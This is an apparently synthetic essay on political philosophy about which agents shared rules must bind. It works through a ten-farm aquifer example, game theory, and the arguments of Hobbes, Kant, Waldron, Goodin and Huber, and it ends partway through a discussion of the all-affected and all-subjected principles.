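# Which agents must be bound by shared norms when their actions affect one another

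## The question and the terms it needs

Agents that can help or harm one another often live under shared rules, such as laws, treaties, customs or the terms of a marketplace. A rule may bind every agent who can affect the others, or only some of them. Political philosophers have long asked which agents a rule must bind to work, and what entitles anyone to impose it on them. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and Immanuel Kant each had an answer, and economists, international lawyers and computer network engineers have since faced versions of the same question. The answer depends largely on what happens to a rule when someone who can affect the people under it is not bound by it. That is a matter of fact, but the philosophers mostly settled it by reasoning rather than observation.

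### Ten farms on one aquifer

Suppose ten farms pump water from the same aquifer, and each can either pump freely or hold back. Holding back costs a farm $3,500 a season, but it also slows the fall of the water table, which is worth $1,000 a season to each of the ten farms, including the one that held back. A farm that holds back while the other nine pump freely ends up $2,500 worse off. If all ten hold back, each loses $3,500 and receives $10,000, a gain of $6,500.

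So every farmer prefers universal restraint to universal pumping, but no farmer who considers only the farm's own profit has a reason to cut back first. The obvious remedy is a rule limiting what each farm may pump. Must it bind all ten? Perhaps binding nine would be enough, or six. Or perhaps exempting even one farm would end the arrangement within a season or two, once the others saw their neighbour pumping all July. Simple arithmetic shows what the farms would earn with only some of them bound. Whether the bound farmers would tolerate the exemptions depends on how farmers behave, and whether they may force the tenth to join is a moral question.

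### Bound, protected, consulted

People who ask whether someone should be "included" in a rule may be asking whether the rule should govern that person's conduct, whether it should protect them, or whether they should have a say in making it. The answers can easily differ for the same person. Suppose a village drinks from the aquifer that the farms pump from. A limit on pumping protects the villagers but barely governs their conduct, because they draw so little water. A tenant who took over one of the farms last month has to keep to the limit but had no part in setting it. An absentee landowner on the water board helps set the limit but neither pumps nor drinks the water.

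Von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, divides orders, permissions and prohibitions into six components, including the authority, who issues the prescription, and the subjects, to whom it is addressed. His list does not include the agents a rule protects. Sociologists do include them, distinguishing a norm's targets from its beneficiaries. The targets of "children should be seen and not heard" are children and the beneficiaries are the adults in the room, whereas in the aquifer case the farms are both targets and beneficiaries.

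Von Wright also gives the example of a captain who tells his passengers that someone ought to leave the overloaded boat. He argues that if the captain has ordered anything, he has ordered the passengers as a group to make sure that one of them leaves, and has given no order to any single passenger. A cap on the aquifer's total yield is a rule of this kind. It binds the ten farms together, and no particular farm has broken it until they have agreed on shares. We therefore can't say which agents a rule binds until we know whether it addresses each of them or the group.

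In democratic theory, the all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and the all-subjected principle is the view that everyone a law binds should have a say in it. Neither principle determines whom the ten farms should bind, although under the all-subjected principle, the choice of whom to bind determines who gets a vote. Below, a *bound agent* is one whose conduct the rule governs, and an *outsider* is one who can affect the bound agents but is not bound.

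### Site and scope

John Rawls held that principles of justice apply primarily to a society's "basic structure", its main political and economic institutions. Many of his readers concluded that duties of distributive justice, which concern how people fare relative to one another, stop at the border, since the world has no such structure. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, objected that this argument confuses the *site* of justice with its *scope*. The site is the kind of thing that principles of justice regulate, such as individual acts, people's characters, rules or institutions. The scope is the range of persons who have claims on and responsibilities to each other. The view that the principles regulate institutions is about site, and does not by itself determine scope.

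Abizadeh argues that a defender of the border can close the gap only by showing that the institutions must exist before any demand of justice arises, which he calls an existence condition. If the institutions are only a means to justice, their absence does not limit the scope of justice, and people who owe each other justice have a reason to build them. He works this through for three theories of what the basic structure is. Likewise, the lack of a water board with authority over all ten farms could equally mean that the tenth farm owes the others nothing or that the ten ought to set one up.

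Abizadeh notes that Andrew Williams uses "scope" for what Abizadeh calls "site". Here *scope* means the set of agents a rule binds. Abizadeh's sense is broader because it includes claims as well as duties. The villagers have a claim on the farms but hardly any duty about pumping, so they are outside the scope of the limit even though it protects them. Among agents able to affect one another, *coverage* is the share that the rule binds. A limit on nine of the ten farms has a coverage of 90 per cent.

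### Norm, agent, interdependence, externality, state of nature

Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for the members of a community, rules that sometimes appear in written law and need not. The breadth is useful, since a water statute and an understanding between neighbours can do the same job. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, keeps the term "social norm" for informal rules and gives exact conditions. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that

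- they believe enough others follow it, and
- they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps stand ready to punish them if they do not.

People can have the preference without the beliefs, in which case the norm exists but no one follows it. "Enough" can also mean fewer than everyone. Bicchieri expects some opportunistic cheating wherever a norm requires people to give something up, and she lets the threshold vary from person to person, so one farmer might keep to a limit if six others do, and another only if all nine do.

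People who accept a norm may still avoid situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. They arranged their lives so that the rule of reciprocity seldom applied, without ever breaking it. Counting the agents a rule binds can therefore overstate how much conduct it governs.

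In this report, an *agent* is anything that chooses between courses of action, including persons, firms, states and some computer programs. Lawyers and economists use the word more narrowly, for someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. The sociologist Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory*, reserves "agent" for that use and calls the one who acts an "actor". The narrower sense still matters here, because a rule against overpumping may be aimed at a hired farm manager, who is an agent in both senses, at the farm's owner, or at both.

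Agents are *interdependent* when what one of them gets depends on what others do. Coleman lists several forms of this, including bargaining between two parties, trade in a market, voting, and work inside an organisation. The simplest form is an *externality*, in which an actor's independent action changes the costs and benefits that others face, as when each farmer's sheep leave less grass for everyone else's. Opp, in *Externalities, Networks and Norms*, gives a harmful example, firms that pollute a river and damage the local fishing industry, and a beneficial one, a new shopping centre that raises the value of nearby houses. Economists usually add that the agent who causes the effect neither pays for it nor gets paid. If one farm pays another to pump less water, the two remain interdependent, but the effect now has a price and is no longer an externality in this narrower sense.

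A *state of nature* is the condition of agents who can affect one another and have no common authority. The concept does not depend on such a condition having existed in prehistory. Some writers did use it to describe prehistory, but Hume thought it a philosophical fiction. A state of nature can also have norms. John Locke's has a law, which is reason, and lacks only a government. Ten farms with no water board are in a state of nature with respect to water, even if they share a police force.

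### Two games that look alike

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on the choices of others, would recognise the aquifer as a many-player *prisoner's dilemma*. The story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has two robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and yet if both confess both do worse than if both had kept quiet. Here are the payoffs to any one of the ten farms:

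| | The other nine hold back | The other nine pump freely |
|---|---|---|
| This farm holds back | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| This farm pumps freely | 9 | 0 |

In both columns, the bottom figure is higher by 2.5. The difference is the same when only some of the other nine farms hold back, because a farm's own restraint always costs it 3.5 and returns it 1. Pumping therefore "dominates" restraint, meaning that a farm does better by pumping whatever the others do. Yet every farm that switches to restraint raises the group's total by 6.5, since the ten farms together gain 10 and the farm pays 3.5.

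Suppose the game is the same except that a farmer who pumps while the other nine hold back loses something worth 4, perhaps because the neighbours stop lending machinery or because the farmer is ashamed. There is no such loss when everybody pumps. The result is an *assurance game*, also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

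| | The other nine hold back | The other nine pump freely |
|---|---|---|
| This farm holds back | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| This farm pumps freely | 5 | 0 |

A farmer who is sure that the others will hold back now does better by holding back too, while one who is sure that they will pump still does better by pumping. Universal restraint and universal pumping are both stable, meaning that no farm gains by departing from either on its own. Any loss above 2.5 would have produced this pattern. Bicchieri argues that social norms generally work this way, turning games in which interests conflict into coordination games as long as people expect enough others to comply. When people lose that expectation, they go back to playing the original game.

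Which farms a rule must bind depends on whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a farmer has no reason to comply even when they expect their neighbours to, so the rule has to cover every farm whose restraint anyone is counting on, with a penalty or something else that changes the payoffs. In the assurance game, a farmer complies once they expect the others to. A rule that binds some of the farms might then lead the rest to comply without being bound, because they can rely on their neighbours' restraint.

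In an assurance game, a farmer who expects the other nine either all to hold back or all to pump should hold back only if he thinks the chance of their restraint is above five in eight. If he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, he will pump. Success is much less likely when it requires everyone, as with a lake that a single polluter would spoil. If each of nine neighbours is as likely as not to comply, and they decide independently, the chance that all nine comply is 1 in 512. Binding a small group may therefore be enough, or a single outsider may ruin the result, depending on how many participants the good result needs.

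The two-player prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to how many agents a rule must bind, because in that game both players must be bound. If only one is, that player ends up worse off than with no rule at all. With more players, partial compliance has this effect only in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Philip Pettit with drawing attention to such cases. If all states but one disarm, for example, the holdout can subjugate the rest, who would have been safer had everyone stayed armed. By contrast, a farm that keeps pumping water while nine others hold back takes advantage of them, but cannot leave them worse off than if nobody had held back. At the other extreme, some goods need only a certain number of contributors. If 25 people can vote and all favour the same candidate, 13 votes win the election and a fourteenth adds nothing. A pasture that can feed a few cows without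 harm is wasted if every herdsman keeps his animals off it. We therefore cannot work out how many agents a rule must bind just from the fact that their actions affect one another.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can show what would justify binding someone, given premises about how people behave. Mathematical models show what follows from stated payoffs, so their conclusions are no more reliable than those payoffs. Experiments can vary one condition at a time. Economic games, for example, let researchers study individual decisions where group and individual interests conflict (Milinski, 2026, *Economic Games*), though usually for small sums and over a short time. Markets and shared networks have real stakes and long histories, but many things change at once, which makes causes hard to separate. Case reports, including the recent ones about AI agents, show that something can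 happen but provide very little evidence of how often it does.

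## Hobbes's argument that restraint must be mutual

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of a decade of civil war in England. He wanted to show why reasonable people would hand most of their freedom to a government. Much of his case rests on the general claim that nobody has a reason to stop preying on others unless the others stop too. The argument has roughly six steps, spread across several chapters.

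1. People are about equal in their power to kill. In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes points out that the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by teaming up with others, so nobody is safe through strength alone.
2. Where no power keeps everyone in check, each person does best to strike first. Some people enjoy conquest for its own sake. The rest would happily live within modest bounds, but cannot hold out for long if they only defend themselves.
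3. This condition is terrible for everyone, so reason tells each person to give up the right to do as he pleases, though only "when others are so too", meaning when they are willing to do the same. Hobbes calls this the second law of nature in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*.
4. Promises do not give people the assurance they need. A covenant, in Hobbes's sense, is an agreement in which at least one party trusts the other to perform later. In the state of nature, whoever performs first may get nothing back, so any reasonable suspicion cancels a covenant that neither side has yet carried out.
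5. People therefore need a common power that can make breaking a covenant cost more than it gains. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, they create one when each of them gives up the right to govern himself on condition that every other does likewise.
6. Once that power exists, or once the other party has performed, keeping one's word is the reasonable course even when breaking it looks profitable. Hobbes defends this step in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, against an imaginary opponent called the Foole.

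Hobbes calls the condition in step 2 a war, by which he means a lasting tendency to fight rather than constant fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. His evidence for it is thin. He asks doubters why they lock their doors and chests at night, but they do that in a country with laws and constables, so this is weak evidence about life without either. He also claims that many peoples in America had no government beyond the family. He was wrong about at least some of them, since the Haudenosaunee had a league of nations with a council. Civil war is his best example, but it shows what happens when a government collapses, which may differ from what happens where there never was one.

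### How many others must hold back

The second law refers to "others" without saying how many. In chapter 15 Hobbes discusses a man who ruins himself by keeping every promise where nobody else does. He also discusses a man who breaks the laws of nature despite having good security that others will keep them, and writes that such a man "seeketh not peace, but war". He does not discuss the case where most but not all of a man's neighbours comply.

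The ten farms on the aquifer can easily end up in that position. If nine hold back and the tenth pumps freely, each of the nine still earns $5,500 a season, less than the $6,500 they would earn if all ten held back but much better than nothing. That loss hardly makes them prey to the tenth farmer, and Hobbes's warning fits disarmed states facing a single armed one much better. How many agents must hold back therefore depends on how much damage one agent that doesn't can do to those that do.

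In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks how large a group must be to keep its members safe. He answers that no fixed number is enough, because the group's size must be judged "by comparison with the Enemy we feare". The group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious enough to tempt him to attack. Small groups are never safe, because a few recruits on one side can decide the fight. Two recruits give one of two five-man bands a 40 per cent advantage, but one of two 500-man armies only 0.4 per cent.

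For defence, Hobbes requires a rule to bind only enough people to deter outsiders, and that number rises when the outsiders grow stronger or join forces. The members must also be under a single, permanent direction. A large crowd in which everyone follows his own judgement can lose to "a very few that agree together", and allies who have won a war fall out once they no longer share an enemy.

### The Foole

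The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is unjust. He asks whether injustice might still be reasonable when it benefits the offender, particularly if the benefit is so great that the offender no longer has to fear anyone, as when a man gains a throne by murder.

Hobbes replies that a reckless act is still reckless even if it happens to turn out well, because we judge a decision by what the person could foresee. He adds that nobody survives in a state of war without allies. A man who openly considers it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him, and he would be foolish to stake his life on that. Someone who usurps a throne also teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

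The Foole's position is close to Hobbes's own. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, suggests that critics could bring the same charges against Hobbes, and *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* presents the Foole as someone who uses Hobbes's principle of self-interest to deny that justice exists. Hobbes holds that people's voluntary acts always aim at some good to themselves. He therefore cannot object that the Foole is selfish, only that the Foole has miscalculated, and whether that is true depends on the circumstances.

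Hobbes's answer works only if the others find out that someone is cheating. He describes a man who declares his policy of deceit, but a competent cheat would keep it secret. The cheat must also need allies, which again depends on the rough equality in step 1, and the allies must be able to shut him out. A band of defenders can refuse to defend a traitor, but if nine farmers pump less groundwater, they cannot stop the tenth from benefiting from the higher water table. They can respond by pumping more themselves, which hurts all ten, or by withholding something else he wants, such as the loan of machinery. Where a group cannot exclude anyone from what it shares, Hobbes's reply gives it little protection, so it needs some other penalty.

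### Whom the argument leaves out

The six steps imply three conditions for being a bound agent, though Hobbes never lists them in one place. The agent must be able to harm the others, or they would not need his restraint. He must be able to understand and accept a covenant. He must also have assurance that the others are bound. Without that assurance, the laws of nature oblige him to want peace but not to act peaceably when doing so would ruin him.

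A wolf meets only the first condition. Hobbes writes in chapter 14 that "to make covenants with brute beasts, is impossible", because they do not understand speech and so can neither accept nor transfer a right. In chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, he writes that over "natural fools", children and madmen "there is no law, no more than over brute beasts", since they never had the power to make a covenant or to understand its consequences. For a related reason, he excuses anyone who, through no fault of his own, could not learn of a particular law.

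These agents can still benefit from rules that bind others. In chapter 15, a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and the servant disobeys. The stranger bears the loss, but Hobbes says the servant has wronged only the master, because his covenant was with the master and not the stranger. By the same logic, a law against hurting children binds adults, and an adult who breaks it wrongs the commonwealth that made it. The law protects children without governing them, as the rule in the aquifer example does for the villagers who drink from it.

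Hobbes writes in chapter 26 that the sovereign, meaning the person or assembly that holds the common power, "is not subject to the civil laws", because whoever can repeal a law can free himself from it at will. The sovereign is exempt despite being able to harm everyone and to understand covenants. The sovereign also promises the subjects nothing. In chapter 18, Hobbes argues that the sovereign cannot make a covenant with the people as a whole, since they are not a single party until they have a sovereign. Separate covenants with each of them would be useless, because no judge could settle a dispute over an alleged breach and everyone would be back to fighting. Hobbes does hold in chapter 30 that the law of nature obliges the sovereign to look after the people's safety, but the sovereign answers for this to God alone.

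The sovereign's exemption fits badly with step 3, since everyone else gives up the right to all things because the others do, while the sovereign keeps it. Another of Hobbes's laws of nature forbids anyone entering into peace to keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep. John Locke later objected that people who guarded against polecats and foxes would hardly think it safe to let lions devour them.

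Hobbes answers in chapter 18 that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because they draw their strength from them, and that anything rulers do to their subjects is slight beside the miseries of civil war. Whether or not this is true of actual rulers, Hobbes is conceding that a rule can work even if it does not bind one very powerful agent, provided that this agent's interests align with those of the people the rule does bind. He can hardly avoid conceding this, because somebody has to enforce the rule, and if another agent enforced it on the enforcer, that agent would be the sovereign.

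In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes says that a man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason to make a covenant with anyone and could have ruled everybody at his own discretion. Hobbes uses the idea to explain God's right to rule, but it also shows how heavily his argument for mutual restraint depends on step 1. People lay down their rights because none of them could win. If one of them could, he would bind the others by his rules without being bound himself.

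Hobbes partly answers readers who doubt that people are equal. In chapter 15, he says that even if nature made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must treat them as equals. This argument rests on bargaining power, so it applies only while those people can disrupt the peace.

### The dissenter

Suppose a majority chooses a sovereign and one man votes against. In chapter 18 Hobbes argues that by joining the assembly the man tacitly agreed to accept whatever the majority decided. This does not cover someone who never attended, and for him Hobbes has a harsher argument. Whether or not anybody asked for his consent, he must either submit or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him "without injustice". He has no duty to join, and the others have no duty to leave him alone. (Kant also thought that people could compel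 such a neighbour to join them, but as a matter of right rather than of safety.)

A commonwealth can have permission to force someone to join without needing to do so. By the measure in chapter 17, a lone dissenter is rarely the enemy a commonwealth has to fear, and it could often ignore him with little risk. Hobbes does not discuss this possibility. A dissenter left outside loses the commonwealth's protection along with its restraints, unlike a child, whom the law can protect without binding.

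### States and bees

Hobbes did not call for a world government, although he should have if people needed a common power whenever they could affect one another. In chapter 13 he describes kings as living "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. This is war by his own definition, but because these rulers also protect their subjects' industry, it does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

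The explanation must lie elsewhere in the argument, most likely in step 1. Anyone can kill a man in his sleep, but a state keeps sentries, and the weakest states can seldom destroy the strongest. Behind the frontier, people can still farm and trade. Hobbes says in chapter 17 that states try as hard as they can to subdue or weaken their neighbours, but he thinks their subjects can live with the result. A state that a rival could destroy in an afternoon with nuclear weapons is much more like Hobbes's individuals, so his argument would favour a common power for such states.

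Bees and ants are a different sort of exception. They live together without government, and Hobbes gives six reasons why human beings cannot. One is that among bees the common good does not differ from the private good, so each bee serves the hive by following its own inclination. Bees affect one another at least as much as people do, but their private interests do not conflict with the common one. Which agents a rule must bind therefore also depends on whether their interests conflict, and how badly they can hurt one another when they do.

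### Agents who do not fear death

Hobbes looks for a motive strong enough to make people keep their covenants. Some people take pride in keeping their word, but he thinks they are too rare to count on, so "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear". Fear of death also comes first in his list of the passions that incline people to peace, followed by the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work. Someone who does not much mind dying has less reason to want peace, and the threat of execution will not make him keep it.

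Hobbes knew that people often risk death for other ends. In chapter 15 he writes that "most men choose rather to hazard their life than not to be revenged", which is why he makes it a law of nature never to show contempt for anyone. He also considers people who believe that killing or deposing a ruler will earn them eternal happiness. He answers that nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death. This answer might make a doubter hesitate, but it is unlikely to stop someone who is already willing to die for that belief.

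Cohen (2002) argues in *Warmongers, Martyrs, and Madmen versus the Hobbesian Laws of Nature* that Hobbes must explain why people with very different aims would all arrive at the same laws of nature, or why it does not matter if some do not. Hobbes presents these laws as conclusions of right reason, yet in the state of nature he leaves each person to decide which reasons govern his own conduct. Martyrs, for example, may take satisfaction in the destruction of their enemies, or in the standing and money their families will gain.

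One defence is that a few exceptions do not matter. Cohen reports that David Boonin-Vail reads Hobbes as assuming only that most people, most of the time, consider their own death the worst evil. Christopher Morris argues that justice serves its purpose as long as few enough people defect. On this view, people who do not fear death are outsiders, and a rule can be effective without them.

This defence is hard to combine with step 1. If the weakest person can kill the strongest, a handful of people who are willing to die can kill almost anyone they choose. They could not conquer a country, but Hobbes's case for mutual restraint began with the danger of being killed, and a few such people are enough to bring that danger back. Whether they are few enough for the defence to work therefore depends on how much damage each can do, as well as on their number.

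A government can still use force to stop people it cannot frighten. Hobbes observes in chapter 14 that armed men escort criminals to prison and execution, since nobody expects the condemned to go quietly, and a locked cell holds even a fearless prisoner. But this is force rather than law, and in chapter 31 Hobbes says that a ruler properly reigns only over those he governs by his word, through promises of reward and threats of punishment. He therefore counts atheists as God's enemies, not his subjects, because they neither hope for God's rewards nor fear his threats. If the same test applies to human rulers, an agent whom no threat or promise can move cannot be bound by a rule, however well he understands it, and others can only guard against him.

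### Which game Hobbes describes

Modern readers disagree about which game from game theory best fits Hobbes's argument. David Gauthier used the prisoner's dilemma in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). That game suits Hobbes's warning in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that whoever carries out his side of an agreement first betrays himself to his enemy. On this reading, the rule needs penalties and must bind everyone whose restraint the others rely on.

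Some of chapter 15 does not fit the prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes says there that someone who breaks the peace despite having security that others will keep it is bringing about his own destruction, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma he would profit. The Foole thinks he is in that game, and Hobbes tells him he is mistaken. The second law, which applies only when others are willing too, reads more like advice for an assurance game.

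Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), asked why there is a war in the state of nature if keeping covenants pays even there, because people meet again and need allies. Cohen notes that she discusses scholars who blame unconstrained passions and others who blame shortsightedness. Hampton herself favoured shortsightedness. Hobbes gives her some support at the end of chapter 18, where he complains that people see every small payment through a magnifying glass but have no telescope to see the distant miseries it prevents.

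In the aquifer example, a farm that pumps freely while the other nine hold back earns $9,000 that season instead of $6,500. If the others respond by pumping freely ever after, it earns nothing from then on. Holding back is then the better choice for any farmer who values a dollar earned next season at more than about 28 cents earned this season. Few farmers are so impatient that they value it at less, though one facing foreclosure might be. On Hampton's reading, the penalties are needed for people like this, and the others would comply once they could trust them to comply. She also treats the choice of a sovereign as a coordination problem, since people may disagree about who should rule but all prefer any of the candidates to none.

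In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Gregory Kavka called the two kinds of people in step 2 dominators, who want power over others for its own sake, and moderates, who would settle for security. Moderates cannot tell which of their neighbours are dominators, so it is reasonable for them to strike first as well. The outcome resembles a prisoner's dilemma, although most of the people in it don't want to exploit anyone.

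A few dominators may be enough to make everyone abandon restraint. Suppose that in the assurance version of the aquifer game, a single dominator among a farmer's nine neighbours would set everyone pumping, and that each neighbour is independently equally likely to be one. The farmer needs a five-in-eight chance of general restraint, so he must put each neighbour's chance of being a dominator below about one in twenty. On Kavka's reading, the rule needs to restrain only dominators, but it has to bind everyone because nobody can pick them out. If people could reliably recognise dominators, a rule binding only them would be enough to let the moderates live in peace.

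## Kant, proximity and those who refuse to join

Immanuel Kant thought that a common law would have to bind everyone even if people could easily pick out the dominators among them. He held that people who live without a common law do wrong even if they all mean well and know this about one another, and that any of them may force the others to accept such a law.

### Influence, neighbours and a round earth

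Kant says in several places whom a common law must bind, and his wording varies. His broadest version, in a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), is that all people who can influence one another must belong to some civil constitution. He accepts the common view that nobody may treat a man as an enemy until the man has done some injury, but only where both live under law. Outside the law, he argues, a neighbour wrongs me by his lawless condition alone, even if he has never touched me or my goods. I may therefore make him either enter a lawful condition with me or leave my neighbourhood.

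The Doctrine of Right, the legal half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), has a narrower test. In section 42, which Jeremy Waldron quotes in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), Kant tells people who are "unavoidably side by side" with others to leave the state of nature and join them in a condition of legal justice. Section 62 covers the whole world. Massimi's *Normative Foundations of Kant's Cosmopolitan Right* (2023) quotes its claim that nature has enclosed all nations within fixed limits, because the earth is a globe, so that they stand in a community of possible physical interaction. People who quarrel cannot keep moving apart for ever, because on a globe they would eventually meet again.

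These tests pick out different people. A Prussian farmer in 1797 could have influenced a merchant in Canton with enough effort, but the two hardly lived side by side. Kant deals with this by varying how much law people must share. In his footnote, he names one kind of constitution for the citizens of a state, another for states in their dealings with each other, and another for people and states across the world. Massimi explains that Kant limited the worldwide constitution to a right of hospitality, which lets strangers visit and propose trade without their hosts treating them as enemies. Strangers may not settle without a contract, and Kant approved of the limits that China and Japan had put on European access to their ports.

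*Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025) cites Kant's statement that right concerns only outward dealings, in which people's actions can directly or indirectly influence each other. Goals and attitudes fall outside it, so a farmer may resent his neighbours provided he keeps to his share of the water.

### Why the law must bind peaceable people too

The footnote sounds like Hobbes when it calls the lawless neighbour a constant threat. In the Doctrine of Right, however, honest disagreement is enough to make people insecure. Kant writes that they can never be secure against violence before they have a public legal order, "however well disposed" they might be, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to him.

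Suppose two farms share a well that can safely yield 100 units of water a day. One farm has 300 acres and two people living on it, and the other has 100 acres and six people. The first farmer sincerely believes that water should be divided by land, so he takes 75 units. The second just as sincerely believes that it should be divided by people, so she also takes 75. Neither is greedy, but together they take 50 units more than the well can safely yield. Each also thinks the other is taking three times the proper share, and may feel entitled to stop it.

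Huber (2016), in *No right to unilaterally claim your territory*, and Varden, in *Nozick's Kantian Roots*, both set out the argument about property that underlies this.

1. Everyone has an equal right to pursue their own purposes independently of other people's choices, as far as this leaves others the same freedom.
2. People need things in order to pursue their purposes, so it must be possible for a thing to be mine and not yours.
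3. When I claim a thing, I put everyone else under a duty to keep off it, which they did not have before.
4. Nobody has the authority to impose new duties on equals just by choosing to. Two people who agree on a division have no such authority over a third.
5. Only a public authority that represents everyone concerned, and no one in particular, can impose these duties. People must therefore create one, and each may compel those who dispute his claims to join it.

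Because of step 4, Kant would require all ten farmers to be bound, not just nine. For the tenth farmer, an agreement among the other nine is only a private one. If he pumps modestly and troubles nobody, Hobbes's fear gives them little reason to bind him. Kant's argument still gives them a reason, because all ten have only a provisional claim to the water until the tenth farmer comes under the same authority.

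Followers of John Locke reject step 3. Huber explains that on their view a claim merely activates a duty people already had, much as my stepping into your path activates your duty not to run me over. A farmer who digs a well and leaves enough water for others would then own what he draws, and would have satisfied justice without joining anything. But the two farmers at the well could each claim to have left the other enough. Varden argues that people have no single correct way to measure the quantity and quality of natural goods, so whoever enforces a measure imposes his own choice on the rest.

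Kant's readers disagree about whether people may refuse to join a state. Varden reports that libertarian readers, such as Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, treat the lack of assurance and of agreed measures as a practical difficulty that makes joining sensible. Others, including Arthur Ripstein and Varden herself, hold that justice without a public authority is impossible in principle, so nobody has a right to stay out. On the practical reading, evidence about how often well-meaning people manage to agree by themselves is directly relevant to whether the law must bind them. On the other reading, they need a public authority however peacefully they live together.

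### Starting with the neighbours

Because the earth is round, Kant's argument potentially gives everyone a duty to live under common law with everyone else, but the two farmers cannot wait for a world government to divide the water from their well. Waldron concludes that people should begin with their neighbours, because conflicts with them over resources will be the most frequent and the most dangerous. Whatever law they settle on is provisional, since it has to extend to others as their dealings spread, and they may have to rethink it then.

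Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, uses this to argue that people should form political communities with whoever lives nearby, especially those they would otherwise be likely to fight, rather than on the basis of a shared culture, language, religion or ethnicity. Two hostile religious groups in one city would have more reason to share a government with each other than with their fellow believers abroad. He adds that law can also regulate distant conflicts, but neighbours clash over so many things that they need the dense and complicated law of a state. His critics object that a political community needs trust before it begins.

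In the 1993 article, Waldron uses "territory" for any area within which people must settle their conflicts to have a stable system for using resources. For groundwater, the boundary of that area is the edge of the aquifer. The area includes a farm 20 miles away that pumps from the same aquifer, but not a farm across the road that draws its water from a river. So even in his version, proximity matters only because conflicts usually come with it.

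### What nearness stood for

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2024) bases an objection on this. He agrees that governing neighbours together once made sense. People who live close together tend to interact more often, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty. But proximity and these features of interaction can easily occur without one another. People may see their next-door neighbours every day but have only a shallow relationship with them, deal with the local undertaker rarely but at an important moment, and stay closely involved with grown children who live abroad.

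Goodin gives two reasons why such interactions call for common rules. If your actions matter to me and mine matter to you, we can probably both do better by taking each other's wishes into account. Standing rules also save effort. If ten farms settled every dispute by separate negotiation, there would be 45 pairs negotiating year after year. Goodin compares this with the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, on which a business hires staff because buying each piece of work on the market would cost more. This second reason bears directly on whom to bind. Goodin says it does not by itself give anyone a vote, because that also requires the premise that people should have a say in the rules that govern them.

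Both reasons depend on nearness bringing frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain interaction, and Goodin thinks it largely no longer does. He imagines a country like Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, whose people deal only with one another and whose policies and laws affect nobody abroad. There, the people who live near one another, the people affected by what the country does and the people who must obey its laws would all be the same. Today, states wage distant wars and dump farm surpluses on foreign markets. They also claim the right to prosecute foreigners who forge their currency abroad, or who plan terrorism anywhere in the world.

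His remedy keeps local governments for local matters and adds a higher tier for matters that cross borders, with votes for outsiders affected by a state's policies or bound by its laws. The same farm could then share a water authority with farms two counties away and a road authority with the village. We would have to ask which agents the rules on each matter should bind, rather than look for one group for all purposes.

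Goodin notes a difficulty with single-purpose bodies such as water boards. In a general election, equal votes are fair because people with little at stake in one matter usually have more at stake in another. Because a water board handles only one kind of matter, these differences may never even out. If the board weights votes by how much each person has at stake, everyone has a reason to exaggerate their stake.

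### A line through a continuum

Huber objects that Waldron's argument works best if people live in clusters with empty land between them, so that each cluster can become a state, but much of the world's population is now spread out continuously. Better information about who deals with whom would not answer this objection.

If a hundred farms spaced one mile apart along a road have to form two districts of fifty, the fiftieth farm will be in a different district from its next-door neighbour, the fifty-first, but in the same district as the first, 49 miles away. Moving the boundary would only separate a different pair of neighbours.

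According to Huber, Waldron answers that fellow citizens become close in another sense. Once people share courts and laws, they deal with each other more than with foreigners across the border, however arbitrary the border was at first. Huber replies that this explains how a state holds together once it has a border, but gives no reason for drawing the border there. He seems right, since an invader could defend any conquest in the same way after a generation or two.

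He returns to the problem in *Putting proximity in its place* (2020), where he argues that nearness is a matter of degree and so cannot be the basis for dividing the world into peoples or territories. It can still guide how existing states organise themselves internally, in a way that makes the difference between insiders and outsiders matter less.

The objection also applies to Goodin's proposal, since frequency, range, depth and certainty are matters of degree too. The objection has less force where effects stop abruptly, as they do at the edge of an aquifer. People can also draw a defensible line through a continuum, as legislators do when they set a voting age even though children mature gradually. But legislators already have the authority to choose an age, whereas people in a state of nature would have to draw the line before they had any common authority.

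### Having a say and being bound

Goodin's higher tier gives outsiders votes under both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles. He first writes that the two principles concern only the right to vote. Later in the same chapter, he writes that they determine who should be governed together under common laws, which is a separate question.

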